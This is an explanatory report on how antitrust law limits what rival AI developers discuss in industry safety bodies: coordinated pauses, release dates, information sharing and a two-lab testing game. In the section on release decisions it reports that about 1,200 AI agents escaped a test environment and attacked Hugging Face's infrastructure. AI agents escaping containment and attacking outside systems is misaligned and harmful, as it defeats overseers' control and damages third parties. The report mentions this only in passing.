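# Subjects Kept Off the Agenda of AI Industry Safety Bodies, and the Safety Work This Excludes

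## AI safety bodies and the competition law they work under

An AI safety body is an organisation in which competing AI developers work together on safety. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits what rivals may agree with one another, and it applies to a safety body as it does to any trade association. Members therefore keep some subjects off the agenda, under a written rule or on a lawyer's advice. These include release dates, whether to deploy a model, the capability level at which a developer should hold back, prices, and customers.

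Some of the same companies now say they may need to slow down together. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging frontier labs (the companies that develop models at or near the most capable level) to slow down until safety research catches up. Two rival chief executives, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, backed him the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight. The heads of rival labs were therefore publicly discussing a subject that their lawyers advise them to avoid in meetings set up to discuss safety.

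Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged pact to slow down. By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

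The Frontier Model Forum is the best known of the safety bodies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes technical reports on testing and safety frameworks, and its members use it to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. MLCommons, an engineering consortium with a much wider membership, produces benchmarks such as AILuminate, which grades chatbots on how often they give hazardous answers. The Partnership on AI, which includes charities and academics as well as companies, writes guidance on responsible deployment. The Coalition for Secure AI publishes security practices.

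### Section 1 and what counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Because every contract restrains somebody, courts read the words as covering only unreasonable restraints. A case therefore depends on whether the companies made an agreement and whether that agreement was unreasonable.

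A company acting alone does not break Section 1, however much it cuts its own output. A lab may shelve a model for a year and publish its reasons. This is the legal appeal of unilateral commitments, which a company makes and can change on its own. But a single promise can cover both unilateral and joint action. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, which would create an agreement to restrict output.

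The Supreme Court described an agreement in Monsanto v. Spray-Rite (1984) as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which need not be written or formal. Plaintiffs mostly prove one with circumstantial evidence. The Court held in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough, because rivals who face the same market often make the same choice independently. The plaintiff also needs evidence that makes independent choice the less likely explanation, such as a shared plan, an exchange of private data, or a move that would have hurt the company unless its rivals made it too.

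That last item is a problem for the labs. The usual case for a coordinated pause (an agreement among developers to stop or slow under stated conditions) is that competition keeps any lab from stopping alone. If several labs then stopped in the same month, their own argument would be evidence that they had made a deal. The subscribers' complaint already cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to the longer Associated Press text of *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

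The rest of the complaint, as Huamani describes it, relies on the essay and the public replies to it. A chief executive who applauds a proposal has not clearly committed his company to anything, and these are so far only allegations. The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of companies agreeing to slow down collectively, but not to each company slowing down by its own decision.

Recent casino-hotel cases show how far a court may go in inferring an agreement. On 29 July 2026 the Third Circuit federal appeals court revived a claim that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates through a shared pricing program. According to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judges relied on allegations that each casino fed current, nonpublic data into the program knowing that its competitors did the same, that the casinos largely followed the program's recommendations,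 and that they set prices against their independent interests. The Ninth Circuit threw out a similar case about Las Vegas in August 2025.

The Legal 500 takes the two rulings as a sign that the law is unsettled. The law firm Mayer Brown is more confident, arguing in *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) that both depend on whether the program pools competitors' nonpublic information. On either reading, a safety body has reason for care because it is a hub to which rivals send unpublished information. An important difference is that the casinos were pooling prices and occupancy figures, not reports of security flaws.

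### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. The standard examples are price fixing and the division of markets. Output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make, develop or sell less, or to do so later, can also be per se illegal. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the steps in Ohio v. American Express (2018). The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition, normally in a defined market. The defendants may then offer a procompetitive justification, and the plaintiff may answer that a less restrictive arrangement could have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs often fail at the first step, so the choice of test strongly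 affects the outcome.

The first step in a rule-of-reason case, defining the market, is unusually hard in AI. In a June 2025 speech, *Antitrust and AI*, Melissa Holyoak, then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), asked whether the general-purpose models behind chatbots compete with search engines, photo-editing software, doctors or teachers (Holyoak, 2025). She did not offer an answer, which a plaintiff would need.

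It is unclear which antitrust test a court would apply to a coordinated pause. Felstead thinks that a pause could be the most practical and useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily construe it as an output restriction. Holland & Knight likewise warn that pacing agreements can look like agreements "to restrict output or slow innovation". A reasonable counterargument is that courts reserve per se treatment for restraints they know well enough to predict the result, and an agreement to delay research for fear of catastrophe is unfamiliar. Holyoak's speech, which was not about pauses, offers some support for both views. Holyoak said that enforcers have "plenty of experience" with agreements between two firms that reduce output, but not much with a technology that may be both a supplier to and a competitor of almost every firm in the economy.

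A restraint on competition is more likely to be lawful when it belongs to a larger legitimate project that reasonably needs it. Lawyers call such a restraint ancillary, as opposed to naked, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* gives the example of product swaps, in which one chemical company sells a competitor's product so that customers are not left short. By analogy, two labs testing an unreleased model together could defend a promise not to release it until the tests were done. A promise among all the labs to release nothing before spring could not be defended this way, because it would not be part of a joint project.

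Even under the rule of reason, a court may reject a lab's argument that safety justifies an agreement with its competitors. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethical code that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable, a question for Congress.

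One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as arguably barring courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Others on the panel thought that ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle genuine safety cooperation. Much probably depends on who benefits. A court can count a safer chatbot as a gain to competition because it is a better product, but it is much less clear that a court could count protection from an engineered pandemic, which mostly benefits people who never bought the product.

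### Competitively sensitive information

Competitively sensitive information means facts such as prices, costs, customers or launch plans that would help rivals align their conduct. A court may treat sharing it with a competitor as evidence of a wider agreement, as the Third Circuit did with the casinos. An agreement just to exchange the information can also be unlawful in itself. In United States v. Container Corporation (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against box makers who gave one another their latest price quotations on request, even though they had never agreed on what to charge.

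Competition depends partly on firms not knowing their rivals' plans. The standard worry about information exchanges, as the former FTC general counsel Abbott (2026) puts it in *Joint Public Inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission*, is that they reduce "strategic uncertainty" and so make collusion easier. Suppose one lab tells another that its next model has failed a biosecurity test and will not be released before March. Even if neither lab has promised anything, the second can now slow its own work or raise prices more confidently, because it knows the new model won't arrive before then.

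Much safety information is less sensitive than this. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares reports of model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques to the sharing of cyber threat data, which the US agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. It places model capabilities, release timing, training investment, deployment conditions and the pace of innovation closer to what antitrust law prohibits. The two groups overlap, because an incident report about an unreleased model also reveals to competitors that the model exists and roughly what it can do. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in 2025, they used only publicly released models. Felstead speculates that fear of regulatory scrutiny may explain this.

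### Who can sue

The Department of Justice (DOJ) can bring civil suits under Section 1 and, against hard-core cartels, criminal charges. The FTC can challenge the same conduct under its own statute. State attorneys general can enforce antitrust law independently, and in several recent merger cases they have publicly disagreed with the federal agencies or sued without them, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General*. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and those who prove a loss recover three times its amount, known as treble damages.

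Favorable guidance from federal agencies therefore gives a safety body limited protection, because it governs how the agencies use their own discretion. According to a Mondaq article, a court may find the guidance persuasive in a private or state case, but aggressive private litigants may still sue AI companies over safety measures that regulators accept.

Private plaintiffs must show an injury that flows from the loss of competition, and lost innovation is hard to prove. In a 2026 ruling described by The Legal 500, Judge Rita Lin dismissed consumers' claims that Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. Lin sits in the federal district where the subscribers filed their suit, and they may have to show that they would have had a better Claude or ChatGPT without the alleged pact.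 Even a weak suit costs money to defend and gives the plaintiffs a chance to demand internal messages.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the EU counterpart of Section 1 of the US Sherman Act. It prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by associations of companies, and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Because it covers associations, it applies directly to the decisions of a safety body. As with a per se offence, the authority need not prove the effects of a restriction by object, but the parties to any agreement can still seek to defend it under Article 101(3). They must show that the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts no more than is indispensable and does not eliminate competition.

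The threshold for finding coordination is, if anything, lower in the EU than in the United States. According to Mayer Brown, the European Commission's position is that it need not prove a formal agreement if it can show a concerted practice or an exchange of information. Damages claims may cost companies more than fines. The Commission fined a group of ethylene buyers €260 million in 2020 for coordinating their negotiating strategies, and by mid-2026 sellers were claiming more than €10 billion in damages, according to Mondaq's article on the chemicals industry.

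### The withdrawn guidelines

Until recently, American companies had official guidance on collaborating with competitors in the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the FTC and DOJ issued in 2000. The guidelines covered joint ventures, research partnerships, information sharing and some trade association work, and offered "safety zones" for certain collaborations, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2025). A safety zone is a form of safe harbour, a rule that conduct meeting set conditions will not count as a violation.

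The agencies had already withdrawn separate safe harbours for information sharing in 2023, according to a client alert on JD Supra. On 11 December 2024 they also withdrew the 2000 guidelines. The FTC's vote was three to two on party lines, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. One stated reason was that the guidelines did not reflect important later court decisions. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies also argued that the guidelines took no account of technologies such as AI and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes", and told businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead.

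Andrew Ferguson, who dissented from the withdrawal, now chairs the FTC. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance and took comments until 24 April. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress on 1 July. The agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement since then, as the Chamber's antitrust panel was still debating on 17 November whether companies working on AI safety needed agency guidance.

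The gap probably matters most for collaborations that are lawful but not clearly so. Abbott told the inquiry that companies unsure whether a collaboration is legal will drop it even when the public would gain. This chilling effect bears on joint testing, shared incident reports and common standards. It explains less about a coordinated pause, because the old safety zones never covered per se illegal agreements, so a naked agreement to slow down would not have been protected in 2023 either. Abbott wants generous new safe harbours for AI research, standards and safety testing, but would still exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation".

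## What the bodies' written rules forbid members to discuss

Now that the federal guidelines have been withdrawn, a safety body's own rules are the closest thing its members have to an official list of subjects to avoid. These rules name fewer subjects than the debate about coordinated pauses suggests. Where their wording is known, they bar members from discussing prices and customers but do not mention release dates, capability thresholds or pauses. No public antitrust policy has been found for the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build many of the most capable models.

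### The published texts

The clearest case is the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), whose members work under rules that another organisation wrote. The *CoSAI Charter* (2024) has no antitrust clause, but CoSAI is an "open project" of OASIS, which hosts companies that write technical standards together. OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* makes a set of antitrust guidelines part of the membership agreement for open projects, so a company accepts them when it signs. The OASIS board adopted the guidelines in February 2008, sixteen years before CoSAI existed. According to its minutes (OASIS, 2008), the board changed the word "Policy" in the title to "Guidelines". The softer title probably makes little difference, since the membership agreement incorporates the document.

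A summary for staff of OASIS's *Antitrust Guidelines* lists four subjects as "strictly off-limits": product pricing, distribution methods or channels, the division of markets or territories, and the allocation of customers or suppliers. A fifth entry covers any other topic that competitors should not discuss. The official text may be more detailed. The ban applies to social events and informal conversations among members as well as committee meetings. It is broader than Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements but not conversations, though plaintiffs look for conversations about prices as evidence of an agreement.

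OASIS relies on its staff to enforce the rule. If a discussion drifts towards a barred subject, staff must redirect it or shut it down at once, then document the incident. They may not advise members on antitrust law, and members have to find their own lawyers. OASIS also warns staff that they can face penalties personally, which gives them a reason to step in early. The staff summary does not require the further precautions that trade associations often take, such as having a lawyer clear the agenda or sit in on the meeting, reading an antitrust statement aloud at the start, or telling members to walk out if a barred subject comes up.

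The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page sets out its mandates, scope, governance and funding but no antitrust rule, and searches for a separate policy found nothing. When it launched in 2023, the Forum promised a charter, a working group and an executive board but did not mention antitrust. It very probably has an internal policy, because its members are direct competitors and trade associations commonly adopt one, which some show only to members. Unless the Forum publishes that policy, any claim that its rules forbid a particular subject is a guess based on the law and on how members behave.

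The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open-source AI and counts safety among its main subjects. When it incorporated, it had more than 180 member organisations and set up two linked non-profits, one for research and education and the other for advocacy and industry standards (AI Alliance, 2025). The foot of its website links to a document called "Competition Law Guidelines", and it is the only one of the five bodies known to have posted its own competition rules.

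No antitrust policy has turned up for MLCommons or the Partnership on AI. MLCommons's published policies cover benchmark submissions and coding standards, and its public antitrust record consists of federal filings. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* reports that MLCommons disclosed changes in its membership on 26 February 2025. MLCommons did so to limit antitrust plaintiffs, in specified circumstances, to their actual losses instead of treble damages. The filing identifies who belongs to the venture but not which subjects members should avoid. The Partnership on AI has a public page on transparency and governance. Its members include charities and academics as well as companies, which would make a private understanding among rivals harder to reach but gives no legal immunity.

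IEEE-ISTO, a standards host outside AI, has a stricter rule. Its *ISTO Antitrust Guidelines* (2008), which govern industry programs that write technical specifications, bar discussion of specific research and development plans as well as prices. The table compares these rules with those of the five AI bodies.

| Body | Document and date | Barred subjects | Subjects open to members | How the body applies the rule |
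|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Antitrust guidelines of OASIS, February 2008; CoSAI charter, 2024 | Prices; distribution; division of markets or territories; allocation of customers or suppliers; anything else unsuitable for competitors. The charter separately leaves out content safety | Secure building, integration, deployment and operation of AI systems | Staff interrupt and record the incident; members consult their own lawyers |
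| Frontier Model Forum | No antitrust policy found; undated mission page | None named; the Forum itself does not lobby | Best practices and standards; safety science; information sharing | No published procedure found |
| AI Alliance | Competition Law Guidelines, date not established | Not established | AI agents; safety and governance; open data and models; evaluation | Not established |
| MLCommons | No antitrust policy found; federal filing, February 2025 | None named | Benchmarks and the rules for submitting results | No published procedure found |
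| Partnership on AI | No antitrust policy found | None named | Guidance on responsible deployment; comments to government | No published procedure found |
| IEEE-ISTO (for comparison) | Antitrust guidelines, December 2008 | Prices; research, sales and marketing plans; confidential product and production strategies; whether to serve particular customers or suppliers; prices paid for inputs; complaints about individual firms | Technical specifications | Exceptions only on the advice of the organisation's lawyer |

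### Which subjects the rules name

Both written lists cover prices and customers, but they word the customer entry differently, and the difference matters for AI. OASIS bars the allocation of customers, which normally means rivals dividing buyers among themselves, while IEEE-ISTO bars any discussion of whether certain customers will be served. If several labs wanted to agree not to give unvetted users access to a model that is good at designing pathogens, the IEEE-ISTO entry would plainly apply. The OASIS entry might not, because the labs would not be dividing customers among themselves.

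The OASIS ban on discussing distribution methods may exclude more safety work than its drafters intended. An AI developer can offer a model through its own servers, where it can monitor users and cut them off, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Many safety researchers regard this as one of a developer's main decisions, since nobody can recall published weights. Read literally, the ban stops CoSAI's members from discussing that decision, because it is a choice of distribution channel. Whether OASIS staff would read it that way is unknown, and the rule doesn't seem meant to stop discussion of how to secure downloadable models.

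The OASIS summary doesn't mention limits on output or release dates, so the case that they are barred rests on more general language. Each member keeps the right to design, develop and market its products independently, and OASIS may play no part in members' competitive decisions. When to launch a model is clearly a competitive decision, so the inference is strong. IEEE-ISTO comes closer to naming release dates, because an unannounced launch date is part of a company's marketing plan and probably of its confidential product strategy too.

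Capability thresholds are the subject that the written bans cover least clearly. Neither list mentions them or anything similar, and the more specific bans do not obviously apply. Labs that publish their thresholds do not disclose a confidential strategy by discussing them. A shared method for measuring whether a model has reached a threshold looks like an ordinary technical specification, which is what standards bodies exist to write. The Frontier Model Forum also has a workstream on the safety frameworks in which labs set their thresholds, so the subject is at least partly on the agenda. The legal risk begins when labs agree on what each of them must do once a model crosses a threshold. That risk comes from the law on output restrictions, and no safety body's published rules spell it out.

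The written rules therefore do not expressly forbid rival labs to discuss pauses, contrary to the usual account, but they contain a general clause that a cautious reader would apply to pauses. In practice, people can read such clauses very broadly. In a 2008 argument on an OASIS mailing list about a proposed standards committee, a participant signing himself Rob (2008) objected to any suggestion that the group act on a particular company's competitive position. "We can't do that. We can't even discuss that," he wrote. The staff summary does not name this subject, but he extended the ban on discussing prices and market allocation to "other similar topics".

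Criticism of a rival is another subject that seldom appears in lists of what the bodies exclude. IEEE-ISTO bars "complaints about individual firms" and other actions that might hinder a competitor. Under a rule like this, a safety researcher at one lab could not tell a meeting that another lab had released a model too early or that its safeguards were poor. The ban has sound antitrust reasons, because competitors have used trade associations to gang up on a firm that undercut them. But it also removes much of the peer pressure that is one of a voluntary safety body's few tools. The Forum may have no such rule. If it has one, its members can discuss weak safeguards in general and the flaws that each company chooses to report about itself.

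Each body's rules also cover only its own members and activities. SpaceXAI, whose chief executive publicly backed Amodei's essay, is not one of the Forum's six members, so the Forum's policies do not bind it. The chief executives' September 2026 exchange took place in public posts, so no body's meeting rules covered it, though Section 1 could still apply.

### Four reasons for a subject's absence

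A subject may be missing from a safety body's agenda because a written rule bans it, lawyers advise against it, the body chose a scope that leaves it out, or members do not want to discuss it. These causes look much the same from outside but call for different remedies. New guidance from the antitrust agencies might persuade a cautious lawyer, but it would not help if members had left the subject out of their charter or did not want to raise it.

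OASIS's written rules ban discussion of prices, customers and market division at CoSAI's meetings, but the ban may make little difference to what members discuss. A committee on securing software supply chains has no reason to discuss subscription fees, and would probably avoid the subject without a rule.

Lawyers' caution is harder to document because their advice is confidential. One visible sign is the information-sharing agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with members' experts and lawyers to settle its scope. Its *FMF Information Sharing* explains that the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Lawyers helped set that scope, but no public record shows whether they removed anything. They may have only written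 down what the engineers wanted to share.

A rule that tells each member to consult its own lawyer, as OASIS's does, probably makes the group more cautious than its average member. An exchange needs every participant's consent, so the most cautious legal department can block a subject for everyone, even if it is wrong about the law.

The charter of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is the best evidence that scope alone can exclude a safety subject. It covers risks such as model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. It leaves out misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, and the generation of malware and phishing messages. Competition law cannot explain these omissions, because MLCommons openly grades chatbots on hazardous answers and the Frontier Model Forum treats advanced cyber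 threats as a central concern. CoSAI states that it wants to avoid duplicating the work of other bodies, including the Forum and the Partnership on AI. A subject's absence from one body's agenda is therefore weak evidence that the industry doesn't discuss it.

The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on significant risks to public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats. Its three mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, advance the science of safety, and help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. None of these gives the Forum a role in deciding what its members build or when they release it. Lawyers may have advised the Forum to keep its mission narrow, but the public documents do not show whether they did.

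Lack of interest is the hardest reason for a subject's absence to detect, because a subject nobody raised does not appear in the minutes. OASIS's rule might help test for it, since staff must document each discussion they shut down. Many documented incidents would show that members kept running into the limits, but having none would suggest either that members did not want to discuss the forbidden subjects or that they had learned not to try. No such records appear to be public. Outsiders do not have even a rule like this for the Forum, so they cannot tell whether a coordinated pause is missing from its agenda because somebody vetoed it or because, until recently, no company proposed it.

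### The Forum's policy against lobbying

The Forum's one published restriction unrelated to antitrust law is that it does not lobby. On 4 June 2026 its executive director, Chris Meserole, appeared before a subcommittee of the US House Committee on Homeland Security at a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he said he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures" and would instead try to inform the debate. He argued that governments and the public need trusted channels for the industry to share what it knows about AI capabilities and risks.

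Meserole also suggested priorities for policymakers, including strengthening existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones and giving companies clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share. These are recommendations by any ordinary standard, though not endorsements of a bill, so the distinction between informing and advocating was not very sharp. The policy seems to keep the Forum from campaigning for particular legislation while leaving its director free to say what would help the Forum do its work.

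The Frontier Model Forum's legal form does not require this restraint. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, and the AI Alliance chose the same category for its advocacy arm. The Alliance's *Leadership* page invites the arm's members to shape its policy positions. The Alliance's *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group* has published a statement opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The Partnership on AI responds to US agencies' requests for views, for instance on models with widely available weights. The Forum's own publications include a section for public comments.

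The no-lobbying policy rules out something that competition law largely allows. US antitrust law gives competitors wide freedom to ask the government together for a rule, even one that would restrict them all. Six labs that could not agree among themselves to delay certain models without antitrust risk could, in principle, ask Congress to require the delay. The Forum would be an obvious place to prepare such a request, but its policy prevents it from making one. Members could lift this restriction themselves, without waiting for a court, an agency or Congress.

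How much harm the policy does is debatable. It binds the organisation, and does not obviously stop members from discussing regulation in the Forum's meetings. Each company also has its own lobbyists, and AI companies have already asked Congress for an antitrust exemption without the Forum's help. The policy may also make the Forum's technical work more credible, because critics would find it harder to dismiss a report on cyber risks as part of a campaign to burden smaller rivals. Still, individual companies tend to ask for rules that suit them, and the Forum has given up the chance to offer lawmakers a shared position from six competitors, which they may find more persuasive than six separate ones.

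### Work that stays open to members

The permitted work is substantial, and much of it concerns evaluation methods. The Forum has workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, in which members can compare ways of testing whether a model would help someone cause serious harm. MLCommons lets companies agree on test questions, scoring and the rules for submitting results. Standards bodies have long been able to bring competitors together to agree on tests because each company still decides what to do about its score.

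Members may also share reports of threats and vulnerabilities, such as a technique that defeats a model's safeguards or an attack they have seen in use, through a private channel at the Forum as well as through publications. It is unclear exactly what this category covers. Meserole asked in particular for guidance on adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission, copying its abilities but not its safeguards.

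The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) does much of the work on shared vocabulary. Its charter includes a taxonomy of AI security risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard that companies can use to judge their own readiness. One workstream extends SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built, to AI models, so that a buyer can check who trained a model and whether anyone has tampered with it since. Another assesses what defenders will need as models become better at hacking. CoSAI releases its documents and code under open licences. This has both practical and competitive advantages, because outsiders can use the results on the same terms as members and have less ground to complain that the big companies have shut them out. The AI Alliance also requires its projects to produce openly accessible results.

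Members can also fund research together. Meserole put the Forum's funding for security research and evaluations at more than $10 million. This is small compared with the members' own budgets, but joint funding can support independent researchers whose findings every lab can use.

CoSAI's scope expressly includes the secure deployment of AI systems, so its members may work out together how to protect a model from theft, monitor it for abuse and limit the damage if an attacker takes control of it. It is much less clear that they may use the same meeting to discuss whether a particular model should go on sale.

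## Release dates and deployment decisions

After training a model, a lab has to decide how long to test it, whether to use it, and when to sell it. A lab can delay one of these without delaying the others, though people who want the labs to slow down often treat them as one decision.

The release date is the day people outside the lab can first use a model. The deployment decision is whether to use the model at all, including inside the company, where staff may have it write code or run experiments well before any customer sees it. The testing period is the time a lab spends looking for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release.

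Delaying a release does little to reduce the risks of internal use. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of the agents were running on an internal research model. An agreement among labs about launch dates would not have prevented this. Longer testing also has a risk, because it keeps a poorly understood model running for longer, and these agents escaped during an evaluation.

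A release can also be partial, so one model can have different release dates for different users. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Anthropic first gave a preview of Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to trusted partners for defensive work.

### Why an agreed delay looks like an output restriction

The leading authority on output restrictions is NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that a television plan for college football violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Under the plan, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) capped the number of games that its members could sell to television. No college could appear more than six times in two years, and none could sell rights outside the plan. When a group of the larger football colleges negotiated a more generous contract with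 NBC, the NCAA threatened to punish any college that took part. The trial court had found that colleges free to sell their own rights would have put many more games on television, at lower prices.

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court explained that judges ordinarily treat price fixing and output limits among competitors as illegal per se, because they are so likely to harm competition. An agreed release date closely resembles an output limit. If four labs agree to release nothing before 1 April, customers have fewer models to choose from until then, and the models already on sale face less competition. The agreement's short duration would be a weak defense, because the NCAA television plan that the Court struck down ran for only four seasons.

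An agreement never to deploy a certain model goes further than a delay because it keeps the product off the market altogether. Internal use is harder to classify. A court might doubt that a model used only inside the lab counts as output, since it isn't sold. But labs use their models to build the next ones, so a joint promise not to do so would probably slow future products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, defines output restrictions broadly enough to include limits on development as well as sales.

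A joint minimum testing period looks most like an ordinary quality standard. It sets no common release date, so a lab that finishes training in January could still release its model two months before a lab that finishes in March. But it does impose a minimum delay on each model, and it assures every lab that no rival will release a model within two weeks of finishing training. That assurance is the purpose of the agreement, and it is also what an antitrust plaintiff would object to.

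Under the NCAA case, labs cannot rely on the difficulty of defining a market in AI as a defence. The Court held that competitors who nakedly limit prices or output cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that nobody has proved their market power. It therefore made the NCAA justify its plan even under the rule of reason. A lab that escaped per se treatment might therefore still have to justify an agreed delay, even if the plaintiff had not first defined a market or proved market power.

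This case also gives weaker support than it may seem to the argument that courts know too little about AI to condemn a pause outright. Felstead's 2025 paper cites it to show that courts may relax the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement. But the Court stated that inexperience was not the reason for its decision. It relaxed the rule because college football cannot exist unless competing teams agree on some restraints, such as the size of the field and who may play, whereas companies can make AI models without any agreement among themselves.

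### The ancillary-restraint argument

The labs' best answer is that the delay is ancillary to a real joint project that reasonably needs it, and so falls under the rule of reason. Judge Frank Easterbrook applied this idea in Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises (1985). Two retailers had agreed to share a building, and each had promised not to sell the other's main products there. Neither would have wanted to invest in the site if its neighbour could take its customers. Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts". Felstead quotes this passage as a possible basis for the labs' defence.

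Two labs might agree to test each other's unreleased models for 45 days, to see whether the models will help someone make a biological weapon, and to release neither model until the tests end. The promise to wait would help, because if one lab released its model halfway through, outsiders could find a flaw that is also in the other lab's model, before that lab has fixed it. The promise would cover only those two models and would expire when the tests end.

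Suppose that four labs agree to release nothing before spring and also pay for a small joint study of biological risks. The study could go ahead without the agreement on dates, so the agreement is not ancillary to it. The NCAA similarly defended its television plan as a joint venture for marketing football. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the colleges still sold their games one by one, and the trial court had found that they could market football just as well without the plan.

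Even the 45-day promise is open to challenge, because a plaintiff would argue that the labs could have protected their findings with a confidentiality agreement and chosen their own release dates. Holland & Knight suggest that a court would view an agreement to slow development very differently from one in which labs invest jointly in safety research "while independently determining our development timelines". If a court accepted that the tests could work with each lab setting its own timeline, it would probably see the promise on dates as unnecessary.

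The ancillary argument is sound, but it protects only a small part of what advocates of slowing down want. It covers holding back the participating labs' models for as long as the joint work requires. It would not cover a general delay to let alignment research catch up, because the delay itself would then be the project. A good motive would not protect such a delay either. In FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990), the Supreme Court treated a boycott by lawyers who represented poor defendants as per se illegal, although the lawyers argued that higher fees would improve their clients' defence.

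One passage in the NCAA opinion is more favorable to the labs. The Court observed that if only one college adopted strict rules, such as a ban on paying athletes, it might soon be unable to compete effectively, so colleges could preserve those rules only by mutual agreement. The labs make a similar complaint about testing. But the Court was discussing rules that gave college football its special appeal to viewers, and in NCAA v. Alston (2021) it declined to treat those remarks as settling whether the NCAA's limits on athletes' benefits were lawful.

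### A game with two labs

A simple game with invented numbers shows why a lab might want its rivals to promise to test for longer. Labs A and B finish similar models on the same day, and each must choose 30 or 90 days of testing. Early customers are worth $100 million in total, which the labs split evenly if they release together. If one releases 60 days sooner, it gets $80 million and the other gets $20 million.

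A model released after 30 days of testing has a 4% chance of causing a serious accident, and one released after 90 days has a 1% chance. An accident at either lab costs both labs $500 million each, because regulators clamp down and customers lose trust in the whole industry. If both labs test for 30 days, the two risks add up to 8%, so each lab expects to lose $40 million to accidents and keeps $10 million of its $50 million in sales. The table gives the results for every combination, calculated the same way.

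| Expected result, $ million | B tests for 30 days | B tests for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for 30 days | A 10, B 10 | A 55, B −5 |
| A tests for 90 days | A −5, B 55 | A 40, B 40 |

If B tests for 90 days, A makes 40 by testing for 90 days and 55 by testing for 30. If B tests for 30 days, A loses 5 by testing for 90 and makes 10 by testing for 30. So A does better with 30 days whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose 30 days and make 10 each, although they would have made 40 each if both had tested for 90.

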